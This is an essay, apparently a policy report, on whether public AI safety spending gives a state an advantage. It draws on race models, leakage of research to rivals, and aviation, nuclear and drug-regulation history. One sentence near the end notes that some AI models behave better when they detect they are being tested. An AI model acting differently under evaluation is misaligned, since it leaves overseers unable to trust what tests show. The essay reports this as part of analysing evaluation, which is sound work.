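performance = *BX*<sub>p</sub><sup>*β*</sup>

safety = *AX*<sub>s</sub><sup>*α*</sup> / performance<sup>*θ*</sup>

*X*<sub>p</sub> and *X*<sub>s</sub> are the amounts of computing power that go to performance and safety, *A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is, and *α* and *β* set how quickly results improve as computing power increases. *θ* is the safety tax. When it is high, better performance makes the system much harder to keep safe. When it is zero or negative, there is no tax. Safety is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a value of 9 means a 90 per cent chance that the developer causes none.

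A developer with a safety of 9 has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If *α* and *β* are both one half and the developer quadruples its computing power for both purposes, that chance falls to about 7 per cent when *θ* is 0.5. When *θ* is 1.5, it rises to almost 14 per cent, because the more powerful system adds more risk than the extra safety work removes.

When competitors are identical, cheaper computing power makes a disaster more likely if *θ* is larger than *α*/*β*, and less likely if it is smaller. Government subsidies for computing power could therefore help or harm safety, depending on a number that nobody has measured well. Jensen and colleagues mention one study in which harmlessness improved with model size about as fast as helpfulness did, which would suggest a fairly small tax.

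The paper also examines subsidies for only one competitor. A large enough subsidy makes a disaster very unlikely, because the other developers can no longer compete and the favourite no longer needs to rush. But this works only if the favourite cares only about winning. A government that also wants advanced AI sooner for its own sake would face a trade-off between speed and safety. It is also hard to imagine the United States or China subsidising its developers so heavily that the other country gave up.

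Small subsidies are riskier. Helping a developer that is only slightly more careful than its competitor can reduce overall safety, because the competitor responds by cutting corners on safety. This should worry anyone who wants to fund a national champion on the grounds that it is responsible. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model on a computer for many combinations of values, which does not prove that they always hold.

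### Two states and a dangerous technology

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models rival governments directly. Two states learn about a technology over time, and in each period a state can wait or deploy a version of it. The most powerful version it can build gives the best chance of a decisive advantage but also the highest chance of a disaster that hurts both states. The model assumes that a disaster is always worse for a state than losing to its rival.

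According to the draft, safety research could make a disaster more likely, because states may start using the powerful version once it is safer when they would otherwise have waited. In one example with fairly low enmity, one state is ahead and each use of the most powerful version carries some risk of disaster. If that risk is above about 20 per cent, both states can hold back while the gap lasts. Between about 17 and 20 per cent, the state that is behind can still hold back. Below 17 per cent, both deploy the most powerful version they have. Research that cut the risk per use from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore increase the overall risk of disaster.

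Economists call this risk compensation, and a familiar example is drivers who speed up because they have better brakes. The effect ends once both states are using the most powerful version, and further safety improvements then reduce the total risk. The danger comes from small improvements, especially between states that aren't very hostile and would otherwise have been patient.

Leakage to a rival can make everyone safer. When enmity is high and the lagging state is fairly capable, *Safety Not Guaranteed* predicts that the lagging state will gamble on a risky version of the technology because it can't win any other way. Catching up gives it less reason to gamble. When enmity is moderate or the lagging state is far behind, closing the gap raises the risk.

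### Can one side slow the others down?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and makes a catastrophe more likely. Once there are enough firms, they keep racing even though each expects advanced AI to do more harm than good. According to Dziuda, a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

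But a firm can sometimes improve matters by itself. If it credibly commits to spending more on safety and moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers teach. A careful, publicly supported AI project could have a similar effect. This is the best theoretical answer to the objection that spending on safety lets a rival win the race.

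Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds a weaker effect. In Gan's example, three racing companies reach expert-level AI in 18 months, while a rule that binds all of them would extend this to 69 months. If only one company slows to the pace the rule would set, the others slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the reduction in risk. Audits don't solve this, because they don't reduce what each company gains from speeding up. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026, requires safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed.

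The main difficulty between states is making commitments believable. A company can publish its accounts or accept an inspector, but a government can hide a data centre. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers a leading country whose rival is six months behind and learns a lot from the leader's work. If the leader stops completely, the rival needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less and less to copy as it gets closer. This leader could therefore run a two-month safety test and stay ahead, though its lead would shrink.

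A pause by both countries avoids that problem as long as each can catch the other cheating in time. This gets harder every month as stocks of computing power grow, because a country that cheated could move faster. In Gan's example, a pause stays worthwhile for both countries for about 19 months. That rises to more than 25 months if both also do safety research that the other can verify, and to almost 32 if monitoring costs half as much. These figures depend on assumed values for what each country wants, but they suggest that research on tools for checking what a rival's data centres are doing would reduce what a country loses by holding back.

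Industry has become more interested in such arrangements. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in September 2026 for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. In the paper's model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety improves at a fixed rate. A public research programme would try to raise that rate.

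### When the rival saves money too

A country can lose ground even with no safety tax, as in the earlier example of a published method that saved a rival's firms as much as its own. Often only part of the saving will leak. Take a state that spends 10 on safety research and saves 20 at home. An equally large rival spends nothing and saves 20*s*, where *s* is the fraction of the home saving that leaks to it. The first state's absolute gain is 10 however much leaks. Its relative gain is

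20(1 − *s*) − 10

which is negative once *s* exceeds one half.

The limit of one half depends on how productive the research is. If each unit of spending saves *r* units at home, the state gains on its rival as long as *s* stays below 1 − 1/*r*.

| Saved at home for every 10 spent | Leakage at which the relative gain disappears |
|---|---|
| 12 | 17% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 50 | 80% |
| 100 | 90% |

Very good research can thus survive a lot of copying. But no return is high enough if the rival gets everything.

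There are no good measurements of *s* for safety research, so its size has to come from how each kind of benefit travels.

For published alignment research, *s* is probably close to 1 when the rival has good scientists, as China does. It launched a counterpart to the Western safety institutes in February 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment, and researchers at Huawei have compared the safety of 32 open models. Similarly, in aviation, foreign manufacturers could read the findings of the British inquiry into the Comet airliner.

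A rival gains from another developer's safety method only if it chooses to use it. Copying another developer's capabilities doesn't necessarily copy the safety too. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), from a Huawei team, found that training a model on another model's output may weaken the safeguards of the model being trained.

Unpublished methods leak less than published ones, but they still leak. Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission that China may want to steal model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), algorithms and the unwritten knowledge of how to train models. He added that AI companies held thousands of newly discovered software vulnerabilities, which made the companies even more attractive targets. So a secret safety finding can be worth stealing, and the state has to pay to guard it.

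A country loses more when its researchers move to a rival than when the rival uses its papers, because a researcher can't work in two countries at once. Suppose a country spends 10 on either research or training, and the result is worth 20. If 30 per cent of the papers' value leaks, the home country still keeps all 20 and the rival gets 6, so after the cost of 10 the home country has a relative gain of 4. If 30 per cent of the researchers leave for the rival, the home country keeps only 14 and the rival gets 6, which leaves the home country with a relative loss of 2. However, the rival has to pay the researchers' salaries, and some emigrants return with new skills.

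Rivals gain least from a state's investment in local resilience. Another country can copy a power company's emergency plan, but it still has to train its own engineers and run its own drills, so *s* may well be close to zero.

### Three replies

The first reply is that a paper rarely contains everything needed to use it. Engineers who developed a method know which settings failed and which warnings to ignore. If a rival has to spend 3 on learning this before it can save anything, the break-even point in the example rises from 50 to 65 per cent. The unwritten knowledge that Lohn expects China to pursue is valuable for the same reason. This reply is reasonable, but it holds only for a time, because a capable rival will eventually work out the details.

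Being first also has some value. If a method is useful for five years and a rival adopts it a year late, the rival still gets four-fifths of the saving, and the relative gain is −6. With a useful life of three years and a delay of two, the rival gets only a third of the saving, and the relative gain is more than 3. AI changes fast, so many methods won't stay useful for five years. But researchers read each other's papers within days, so a two-year delay is unlikely for anything published.

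The third reply is that leakage can benefit the state that did the research. If a rival's accidents would also do damage at home, making the rival safer saves that state money. If everything leaks and the rival's safer systems prevent damage worth another 5 to the state that did the research, its absolute gain rises from 10 to 15. Its position relative to the rival is still 5 worse, so this reply should persuade a government that wants its citizens to be safe and prosperous, but not one that cares only about its lead. Similarly, in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, every team with enmity below 1 would rather lose to a careful rival than to a reckless one.

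### To publish or to withhold

Secrecy keeps more of the benefit at home, but it usually makes the research worse. Outsiders can't find mistakes in a method they haven't seen, and hospitals or small firms in the same country can't use it. The numbers below continue the example, with a fifth of the saving leaking despite secrecy. In the last row, secrecy also reduces the home saving by a quarter.

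| Policy | Saved at home | Saved by the rival | Absolute gain | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | 20 | 20 | 10 | −10 |
| Withhold, with no loss of quality | 20 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Withhold, and miss some mistakes | 15 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

In the last case, a state gives up half of its gain to get a lead, and the two countries together save 18 instead of 40.

If both countries do research, both gain less when they keep their results secret. When each spends 10 on a different problem, each saves 40 and gains 30 if both publish, but gains only 10 if both withhold their results and nothing leaks. Neither is ahead in either case. Yet a government that cares only about its lead will withhold its results whatever the other does, because publishing helps only the rival. A government that cares about its absolute gain loses nothing by publishing and has good reason to offer to exchange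 results.

Race models differ on whether secrecy about capabilities makes a race safer. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance of capabilities does, though they noted that secrecy can also prevent the trust that an agreement needs. Jensen and colleagues cite later work in which revealing capabilities usually reduces the risk, except in very fierce races where cutting corners almost guarantees victory. A government could publish its safety methods without revealing how powerful its best model is.

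A state can also share some safety findings and withhold others. A training method that stops agents from cheating does the most good if everyone uses it. Instructions for breaking into a model, or the questions in a secret test, are better withheld, at least until developers have fixed the weakness.

Findings that make AI both safer and more capable are the hardest to classify. Training models with human feedback was one of these. Publishing the method saved other developers a great deal of work on making their models behave as intended, and also helped them build products to compete with OpenAI's.

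## What aviation, nuclear power and medicines show

Nobody has measured how much of the benefit of AI safety research goes to rival countries, but there is better evidence from older industries. Matheny named aviation and medicines as industries in which safety helped American firms to lead, and nuclear power as one in which accidents set the country back. Research by historians and economists on all three industries supports him on some points and contradicts him on others.

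### Britain's lead in jet airliners

Britain put the first jet airliner into service on 2 May 1952, when a de Havilland Comet left London for Johannesburg. The state had backed the Comet from the start. A wartime committee under Lord Brabazon listed the airliners Britain should build after the war, the Ministry of Supply ordered the two prototypes, and the state-owned airline BOAC bought the first production aircraft.

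Between May 1953 and April 1954, three Comets broke up in the air, killing 99 people. The government grounded the fleet and gave the investigation to its own laboratory, the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough. Navy ships recovered much of one wreck from the sea off Elba. The laboratory's engineers put a whole Comet cabin in a tank and pumped water in and out to imitate the pressure change on each flight. The cabin split after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. Repeated stretching had started cracks in the metal skin near the corners of openings, a process called fatigue.

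In De Havilland's own test, a section of cabin survived about 18,000 cycles of pressure, but the aircraft lost off Elba had made only 1,290 flights. The test was misleading because engineers had earlier overloaded the same section to check its strength, which toughened the metal where cracks would otherwise have started.

The government published the findings in early 1955, so de Havilland's American competitors, Boeing and Douglas, could use them for free. De Havilland's chief test pilot, John Cunningham, later recalled that American manufacturers had admitted the same thing would have happened to them if it hadn't happened to the British first.

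Britain paid for the research and the United States took the market, but Boeing's engineers made many of their decisions about the 707 airliner without the inquiry's findings. The prototype first flew in July 1954, before the inquiry had reported. The engineers had learned to build large jets by making bombers for the US Air Force, which then bought hundreds of tankers derived from the same prototype. In *Technical Change in the Commercial Aircraft Industry, 1925–1975* (1981), the economists David Mowery and Nathan Rosenberg attribute much of the American industry's progress to federal research and military spending.

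An improved Comet began flying the Atlantic on 4 October 1958, and Pan Am's first 707 followed on 26 October. Britain's lead, which would have been almost six and a half years, had shrunk to 22 days. The 707 also carried about twice as many passengers. De Havilland built 114 Comets of all types, while Boeing built about 1,000 707s, including military versions, and Douglas built 556 DC-8s.

The crashes damaged a national lead, as Matheny fears an AI accident would. They may not have decided the commercial outcome, because the small Comet would have had to compete with bigger American jets anyway. The case does suggest that early testing can save money, since testing a complete cabin in a tank before 1952 would have cost very little compared with keeping the Comet off passenger routes for more than four years.

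### Certificates as a way into foreign markets

An airliner needs a certificate from the regulator of the country where it was designed, and then acceptance from the regulator of each country where airlines register it. American and European regulators accept much of each other's work, so Boeing and Airbus can avoid repeating many tests.

China has found this trust hard to gain. Its state-owned planemaker, COMAC, designed the C919 to compete with the Boeing 737 and the Airbus A320. Chinese regulators certified it in September 2022, and it entered service in May 2023. In 2025 the head of the European regulator, Florian Guillermet, said European approval would take another three to six years. COMAC could still sell hundreds of aircraft to Chinese airlines, but its domestic certificate did little to help it enter the European market.

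This is the best evidence from aviation that public spending on safety can bring an advantage that rivals can't quickly copy. A foreign regulator has to watch another country's engineers work for years before it relies on their judgement. However, Airbus gains as much as Boeing does, so the advantage puts the United States ahead of China but not ahead of Europe. Political rivalry may also slow approvals, so it's hard to tell how much of COMAC's difficulty is due to safety concerns.

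*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) recommends aviation's rules as a model for AI developers. Aircraft software has to meet the DO-178C standard, which requires developers to document each stage of their work so that authorities can audit it. The paper argues that these demands helped innovation by reducing uncertainty about who would be liable for an accident. That is plausible for aircraft, which stay in service for decades and come from a few large firms. A small AI company that changes its product every month might find the same paperwork much more burdensome.

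### What Boeing lost

Trust between regulators can also disappear quickly. Boeing's 737 MAX had software that relied on a single sensor and could push the aircraft's nose down without the pilot's command. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on two flights, which crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

Center for AI Policy's *What Boeing's Negligence Reveals About Corporate Incentives* (2024) compares the case with AI and argues that companies under pressure to launch a product will take shortcuts even if their executives care about safety. It appeared the week Boeing agreed to plead guilty to fraud for withholding information about the software from regulators. But a judge rejected the plea deal in December 2024 and dismissed the charge in November 2025 at the government's request.

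In January 2020 Boeing estimated that the grounding of the 737 MAX would cost it more than $18 billion, not counting lost orders. Its airliner deliveries fell from 806 in 2018 to 380 in 2019, while those of Airbus rose from 800 to 863. Europe gained this advantage because an American manufacturer failed, not because it had spent anything extra on safety.

The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), also lost influence. Other countries had usually followed its lead on American aircraft, but China grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019, and most of the world had done the same before the FAA acted two days later. European regulators then carried out their own review and let the aircraft fly again in January 2021, two months after the FAA did.

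The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. Its acting head told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more staff and another $1.8 billion to do all such work itself. If the $1.8 billion were a yearly cost, preventing one loss the size of Boeing's every ten years would cover it. But more inspectors might not have found a fault that Boeing had withheld information about. Cheaper changes, such as requiring Boeing to disclose everything the software could do, might have achieved more.

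### An industry that avoids competing on safety

Will Hunt interviewed people in the aviation industry for *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020) to learn whether competition was pushing it to adopt AI recklessly. Gupta's *Research summary* (2020) reports that Hunt found little evidence of this and instead saw a gentle race to the top. Companies were using AI for tasks such as predicting maintenance needs, planning routes and helping people make decisions, but were not giving it control of the aircraft. Military aviation was even more cautious.

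Airlines run on thin margins and wanted the savings from automation, but a manufacturer could lose its reputation and future contracts after a crash. Certification was slow, and there was no agreed way to show that an AI system was safe in varied conditions. Companies therefore waited for regulators to set standards. Hunt recommended more public investment in testing, common international standards, and more information-sharing about failures.

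Hunt also expected firms that invested early in safety to gain an advantage once regulators allowed AI into critical systems. That is close to the claim about national investment, but it was a prediction about companies rather than states. The interviews also took place in an industry that already had strict regulators, so they can't show how AI developers would behave without any. Drone makers and armies at war have since moved much faster than the cautious military engineers Hunt heard about.

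One of Hunt's examples counts against Matheny's idea of safety as a "differentiator". Airbus once ran an advertisement implying that its aircraft were safer than Boeing's. Any talk of danger makes passengers nervous about flying in general, and airlines objected so strongly that Airbus withdrew the advertisement. Aviation became very safe partly because companies agreed not to compete over safety.

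Airlines share a great deal of safety information. *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (University of North Dakota, 2025) describes a system in which anyone in aviation can report a mistake anonymously and without punishment. Analysts combine these reports with other data to find hazards before they cause a crash. The risk of dying on a US airline flight is now less than 1 in 98 million. This is a very large absolute gain, and it depends on a practice that also benefits competitors.

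### Reactor orders before and after Three Mile Island

Writers on AI usually cite nuclear power as a warning. An article in Just Security, an American law and policy journal, argued in 2025 that a single AI disaster could turn the public against the technology, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl turned it against nuclear power, and let other countries overtake the United States. For that reason, it opposed cuts to the government's AI Safety Institute. The National Interest (2025), by contrast, credited the safety rules that grew out of a 1954 law with helping the United States lead in nuclear technology.

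The US government paid for more than safety rules. It developed light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant, to power submarines, and then subsidised civilian versions at home and in Europe. According to *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024), this support made them the dominant design even though some engineers considered other types better. Early American leadership in nuclear power is therefore weak evidence that spending on safety in particular gives a state an advantage.

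On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after equipment failed and operators made mistakes. People living nearby received, on average, less radiation than they get from natural sources in two days. The political effect was far larger. The Wilson Quarterly's *Atomic Energy, 1945-1985* cites a poll from just before the accident in which Americans favoured building more plants by 53 per cent to 29. Afterwards opponents became the majority for the first time.

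Yet utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors years earlier. These figures come from the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 42 | 0 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 |

By the end of 1978, utilities had made 53 (43 per cent) of the 124 cancellations that the agency counts up to 2003. Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island*, use a slightly different count and put the share at 40 per cent.

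The main reason was that Americans needed less electricity than utilities had expected. In *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, Koomey and Hultman (2011) show that demand grew by about 7 per cent a year until the oil crisis of 1973, and by about 3 per cent from the late 1970s. Utilities usually aim for 15 to 20 per cent more capacity than peak demand requires, but by 1975 they had 35 per cent more. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* records that utilities put off about half of all nuclear projects in the second half of 1974. Interest rates then rose to about 20 per cent around 1980, which made plants that took a decade to build ruinously expensive to finance.

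Safety concerns contributed to the decline even before the accident. Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten* reported soon afterwards that safety and environmental concerns had helped lengthen construction times from about seven years in 1970 to twelve. But Koomey and Hultman point out that costs also rose in France, Germany and Britain, which had no comparable accident.

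Cancellations rose only slightly after the accident, from an average of about nine a year in 1975 to 1978 to ten a year in 1979 to 1984. But the later cancellations cost utilities more, because many involved reactors already under construction, on which utilities had spent heavily. Poberejsky and Gex count 32 reactors that utilities abandoned during construction between 1980 and 1984, compared with only three before the accident.

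Poberejsky and Gex estimate that the United States would have about 200 more reactors today if the accident had not happened. They used synthetic control, a method that combines data from other countries to estimate how many reactors the United States would have built without the accident. Their estimate is hard to reconcile with the number of reactors that utilities were ordering. Utilities cancelled 71 orders from 1979 onwards, so even if they had completed every one, the other 130 or so reactors would have needed new orders. At the pace of 1975 to 1978, placing those orders would have taken about 40 years, and in those four years utilities cancelled nearly three times as many reactors as they ordered. Some countries in the comparison also had state-owned utilities that could keep building when demand was weak.

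The fall in reactor construction after Three Mile Island seems to have been mostly in the United States. *Measuring the impact of nuclear accidents on energy policy* (Csereklyei, 2014) covers reactor construction in 31 countries from 1965 to 2009. Three Mile Island had a lasting effect in the United States but no negative effect on construction worldwide. Chernobyl had a negative effect worldwide, which wore off in some regions after ten to thirty years. This contradicts the article in Just Security, which links Three Mile Island to a 72 per cent fall in reactor construction globally. Csereklyei's study is the better guide because it also accounts for energy use and countries' existing commitment to nuclear power.

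If, as Csereklyei's result suggests, a medium-sized accident mostly turns people against a technology in the country where it happens, preventing one protects both that country's people and its position relative to other countries. Matheny's warning is therefore partly right. An accident can hold a country back while others carry on, but the American nuclear industry was already in serious trouble for other reasons.

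Better safety and management later helped American reactors produce more electricity. After the accident, American utilities set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. *AI and Global Security* (2026) treats self-regulation of this kind in several industries as a model for AI. In 1979 American reactors produced 58 per cent of the electricity they could have produced by running at full power all year. By 2003 the figure was 88 per cent. For the 2003 fleet, the difference came to about 258 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or a third of its output. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram traced part of the improvement to deregulation and mergers, so inspections can't explain all of it. Most of the gain stayed in the United States, since a well-run plant in Illinois doesn't benefit an electricity customer in France.

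### Did safety approval sell Korean reactors?

South Korea kept building reactors while the United States stopped. In December 2009 a consortium led by South Korea's state-controlled utility, KEPCO, won a contract worth about $20 billion to build four reactors in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). It beat a French group and a partnership between General Electric and Hitachi.

*Prime Contractor Selection*, a page by the plant's operator, Nawah, lists safety first among five criteria that 75 experts used to judge the bids. World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the United Arab Emirates* says the Korean design, the APR1400, was developed from the System 80+, an American reactor that US regulators had already certified.

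But approval of the APR1400 itself can't have won KEPCO the UAE contract. Gulf News' *KEPCO Arab world's first nuclear energy plant utilises Korean nuclear technology* cites the design's 2017 endorsement against European utilities' requirements and its 2019 certification by US regulators as proof of its safety, but both came years after the sale. The UAE's own regulator was less than three months old when the country chose KEPCO. General Electric and Hitachi lost the bid despite offering a design that US regulators had certified in 1997.

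Berthélemy and Lévêque (2011), in *Korea nuclear exports*, explain South Korea's reactor sale to the UAE mainly by price, a good record of finishing on time, and politics. The forecast cost of building an APR1400 in Korea, before interest, was $1,550 per kilowatt of capacity, compared with $3,860 for the French reactor under construction at Flamanville. KEPCO seems to have given up most or all of its profit. It also accepted the construction risks. A Korean state bank promised a $10 billion loan. The South Korean president visited the UAE five times, and South Korea sent special forces to train Emirati soldiers.

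Korea's record of dependable operation probably helped. Its reactors ran at more than 93 per cent of their potential output, the best record in the world, and had very few unplanned shutdowns. A buyer could see that record without relying on a certificate. But it came from decades of continuous building and operation, so it's hard to say how much of it was due to spending on safety.

The United States kept a small share of the gain. Westinghouse, which owned the original American design, was due to receive about 7 per cent of the contract, or $1.3 billion, while bearing little of the risk. US export law also gave Washington the power to block the sale. Both the fee and the veto came from owning a design that Korean engineers still partly depended on, so a published safety method would have provided neither.

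Korea's next negotiations went badly for reasons unrelated to safety. Talks with Turkey failed over electricity prices and finance, and Jordan left KEPCO off its shortlist after disagreements about the site and funding. In 2012 investigators in Korea discovered that suppliers had forged quality certificates for thousands of reactor parts, but the UAE didn't cancel its contract. It seems that vendors in this market need enough approval to be taken seriously, and that buyers then choose between them on price, finance and delivery.

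### The 1962 drug law

Matheny cites Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) who refused in 1960 to approve thalidomide until its maker provided better evidence. The drug, which doctors in other countries gave to pregnant women for nausea, caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children, very few of them American. Congress responded in 1962 with a law requiring companies to prove that a new drug works before they sell it.

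The story supports public spending on expert reviewers, but it is weaker evidence for the 1962 law. Cato Institute (2024) points out that the FDA had not rejected thalidomide when the harm came to light, and argues that it might have approved the drug eventually. It quotes two drug researchers who thought that even the new law would not have kept thalidomide off the market. Companies had been required to show that their drugs were safe since 1938, and the main addition in 1962 was proof of effectiveness.

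*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) is the best-known attempt to work out whether that addition was worthwhile. Sam Peltzman, an economist, compared the money patients saved by not buying useless drugs with the value of good drugs that never reached them. Companies introduced an average of 42 drugs a year with new active ingredients between 1951 and 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman concluded that patients lost much more than they gained, and that the net effect was like a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on their spending on medicines.

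Critics of the estimate argue that some of the decline may have had other causes, such as scientists running out of easy discoveries. The number of new combinations and versions of existing drugs was already falling, from 352 a year in 1955–58 to 239 in 1959–62, before the law could have had much effect. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), by Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas, compares the United States with Britain, where the rules were looser. The number of new drugs for each dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. If Britain shows what would have happened anyway, the American law about doubled the cost of discovering a new drug, which is a large effect but much smaller than the raw decline suggests.

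Peltzman may also have underestimated how many useless drugs were on sale. After 1962 the FDA reviewed medicines it had approved under the old rules. By 1984 it had ruled on about 3,300 of them and found almost a third ineffective.

Delays in approving drugs also mattered for the United States' position, because strict approval sent some American production overseas between 1963 and 1973. The Cato Institute's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies* reports that the FDA approved no new drugs for high blood pressure in those years, while new ones kept appearing in Britain. American companies began launching drugs abroad first, and because US law barred them from exporting drugs that the FDA hadn't approved, they had to build factories in other countries to do so.

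*Peltzman Revisited*, a newer study, finds that the value of fast approval depends on the product. It estimates that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. It also finds that easier approval of generic drugs, which are cheaper copies of existing ones, discourages innovation somewhat but saves consumers more than they lose as a result. An AI regulator would face similar choices. A two-month delay for checks might matter little for a hospital system that stays in use for years, but a lot for a tool that detects a cyberattack already under way.

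None of this evidence concerns the return on public research into drug safety. Companies paid for the trials, which cost far more than the FDA's taxpayer-funded reviewers. The 1962 law is therefore a better guide to compulsory AI testing than to a government laboratory that publishes its methods.

### What a regulator's reputation is worth

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, by contrast, argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the FDA, that the agency's power comes largely from its reputation for scientific skill and for protecting the public. After thalidomide, that reputation spread to other countries. Foreign regulators borrowed the FDA's ideas about what counts as good evidence, including the division of trials into three phases, from a small test of safety to a large comparison of patients who do and don't receive the drug. Companies around the world planned their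 research with the FDA in mind.

This influence resembles the Brussels effect, since the size of the American market gave companies a strong reason to satisfy the FDA. But according to Carpenter, other regulators copied the FDA's methods partly because they respected its scientists, and a large market alone doesn't earn that respect. A government that pays for excellent AI testers might earn similar respect, which a rival couldn't gain by using the testers' published research.

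Swiss and British companies could run the same trials and get the same approval, though, so the FDA's influence didn't give American companies an exclusive advantage. American companies later did very well in medicines, but they also had high domestic prices, strong patents and generous public funding for medical research, so the FDA alone doesn't explain their success.

Britain offers better evidence that strict rules can strengthen a country's firms. *Implicit Industrial Policy* (Thomas, 1994) compares the British and French drug industries. Thomas argues that demanding safety rules and open competition forced out weak British companies and pushed the rest to develop drugs that would sell worldwide, while France protected companies that made minor products for the home market. This fits the Porter hypothesis well. But Britain also set drug prices in a way that rewarded research, and a comparison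 of two countries can't separate the effects of safety rules, competition and pricing.

### Where AI is different

Software is much easier to copy than an airliner or a reactor. A manufacturer that read the Comet report still needed a factory and years of flight tests to profit from it. An AI developer may be able to use a published safety method almost at once, so less of the benefit stays with the country that funded the method. Easy copying also makes repairs faster, because a developer can fix every copy of a faulty model in a day, while Boeing had to modify its aircraft one at a time.

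AI products also change more quickly. An aircraft keeps roughly the design that its regulator approved, and a medicine contains the same compound for decades. A developer may update a model every few weeks, so a certificate may cover a version that nobody uses any more.

AI failures are harder to trace than aircraft failures. Investigators found the cracks that destroyed the Comets, but when an AI system makes an error, a person often had a chance to catch it. Kierans and colleagues describe this difficulty in health care, where a doctor and an AI system may both contribute to a wrong decision. After the missile strike on the school in Minab, officials and Palantir disagreed about how much the software had contributed. When nobody can tell what caused the harm, a safer AI product is less likely to earn the trust that a safe airliner does.

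Nuclear law offers a partial remedy. A plant's operator is liable for damage that outsiders cause if it failed to take adequate security measures, and Kierans and colleagues want AI companies to be similarly responsible for misuse. A 1957 law also caps what American operators would have to pay after an accident. Similar rules for AI would make clear whom the victim of an accident could sue, but wouldn't help engineers work out what to fix.

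Finally, regulators have no settled test of whether AI is safe. Aircraft engineers count pressure cycles, and drug researchers count strokes and deaths. These measures can mislead, as de Havilland's cabin test did, but experts in different countries broadly agree on what they mean. AI testers rank the same models differently, and some models behave better when they detect a test. A national certificate for AI is therefore worth less abroad today than an aircraft certificate. A country whose scientists develop a test that others accept could gain considerable influence, as the FDA did with its three phases of drug trials.

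The table below shows how each of the three industries measures up to the conditions that safety spending must meet to give a state an advantage. The last condition is the hardest to judge, because nobody can observe what would have happened if governments had spent the money on something else in the 1950s.

| Industry | Did safety spending cause the benefit? | Did the state that paid keep enough of it? | Did it beat other uses of the money? |
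|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Yes for safer flying; doubtful for market leadership | Little of the Comet findings; more of the trust behind certificates, which the US and Europe share | Unclear; military orders probably did more for American manufacturers |
| Nuclear power | Partly for more reliable plants; doubtful for Korean exports | Yes for extra electricity at home | Unclear; price and state finance mattered more in the UAE |
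| Medicines | Yes for keeping thalidomide out; unclear for the success of American firms | Yes for patients' safety; foreign firms could use the same approval | Peltzman found a net loss from proof of effectiveness; unclear for safety checks |

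## What states outside the lead can gain

Britain paid for the inquiry into the Comet crashes, and American manufacturers used the findings for free. A country without a leading AI developer is in a similar position, because most of the models its scientists make safer belong to foreign companies.

Suppose British testers find a weakness in an American model, and fixing it is worth $500 million. The developer gets $100 million of that through higher prices, and its customers keep the other $400 million. If 3 per cent of the customers are British, Britain gains $12 million, or 2.4 per cent of the total benefit. If 30 per cent are American, the United States gains $220 million, including the developer's $100 million. The country that hosts the developer gains far more because it also sells the safer product. But Britain isn't trying to overtake the United States in AI, and the test is still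 worthwhile for Britain if it cost less than $12 million.

A smaller state can still choose a field where modest spending makes a difference. Five American technology companies are expected to have more than $700 billion in capital spending in 2026, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). The £66 million a year that Britain gives its AI Security Institute would cover little more than an hour of that. Yet it makes the institute the best-funded government body that regularly tests leading models, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The United States could catch up cheaply, though. The $84 million a year that IFP wants for CAISI would roughly match the institute's funding.

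Some politicians elsewhere want to follow Britain. In *Supercharging our AI safety institute now could make all the difference*, the Australian MP Kate Chaney (2026) objects that her country's institute has only A$30 million over four years, while Britain's gets 16 times more. She believes the British institute has brought the UK "enormous credibility and business opportunities in AI", though there is much better evidence for the credibility than for the business opportunities.

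### What Britain's institute obtained

The UK's AI Security Institute employs more than 100 technical staff and has priority use of public computing worth over £1.5 billion. Its leaders include former researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Under voluntary agreements, developers let it test models before release. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the institute was one of a handful of organisations given early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

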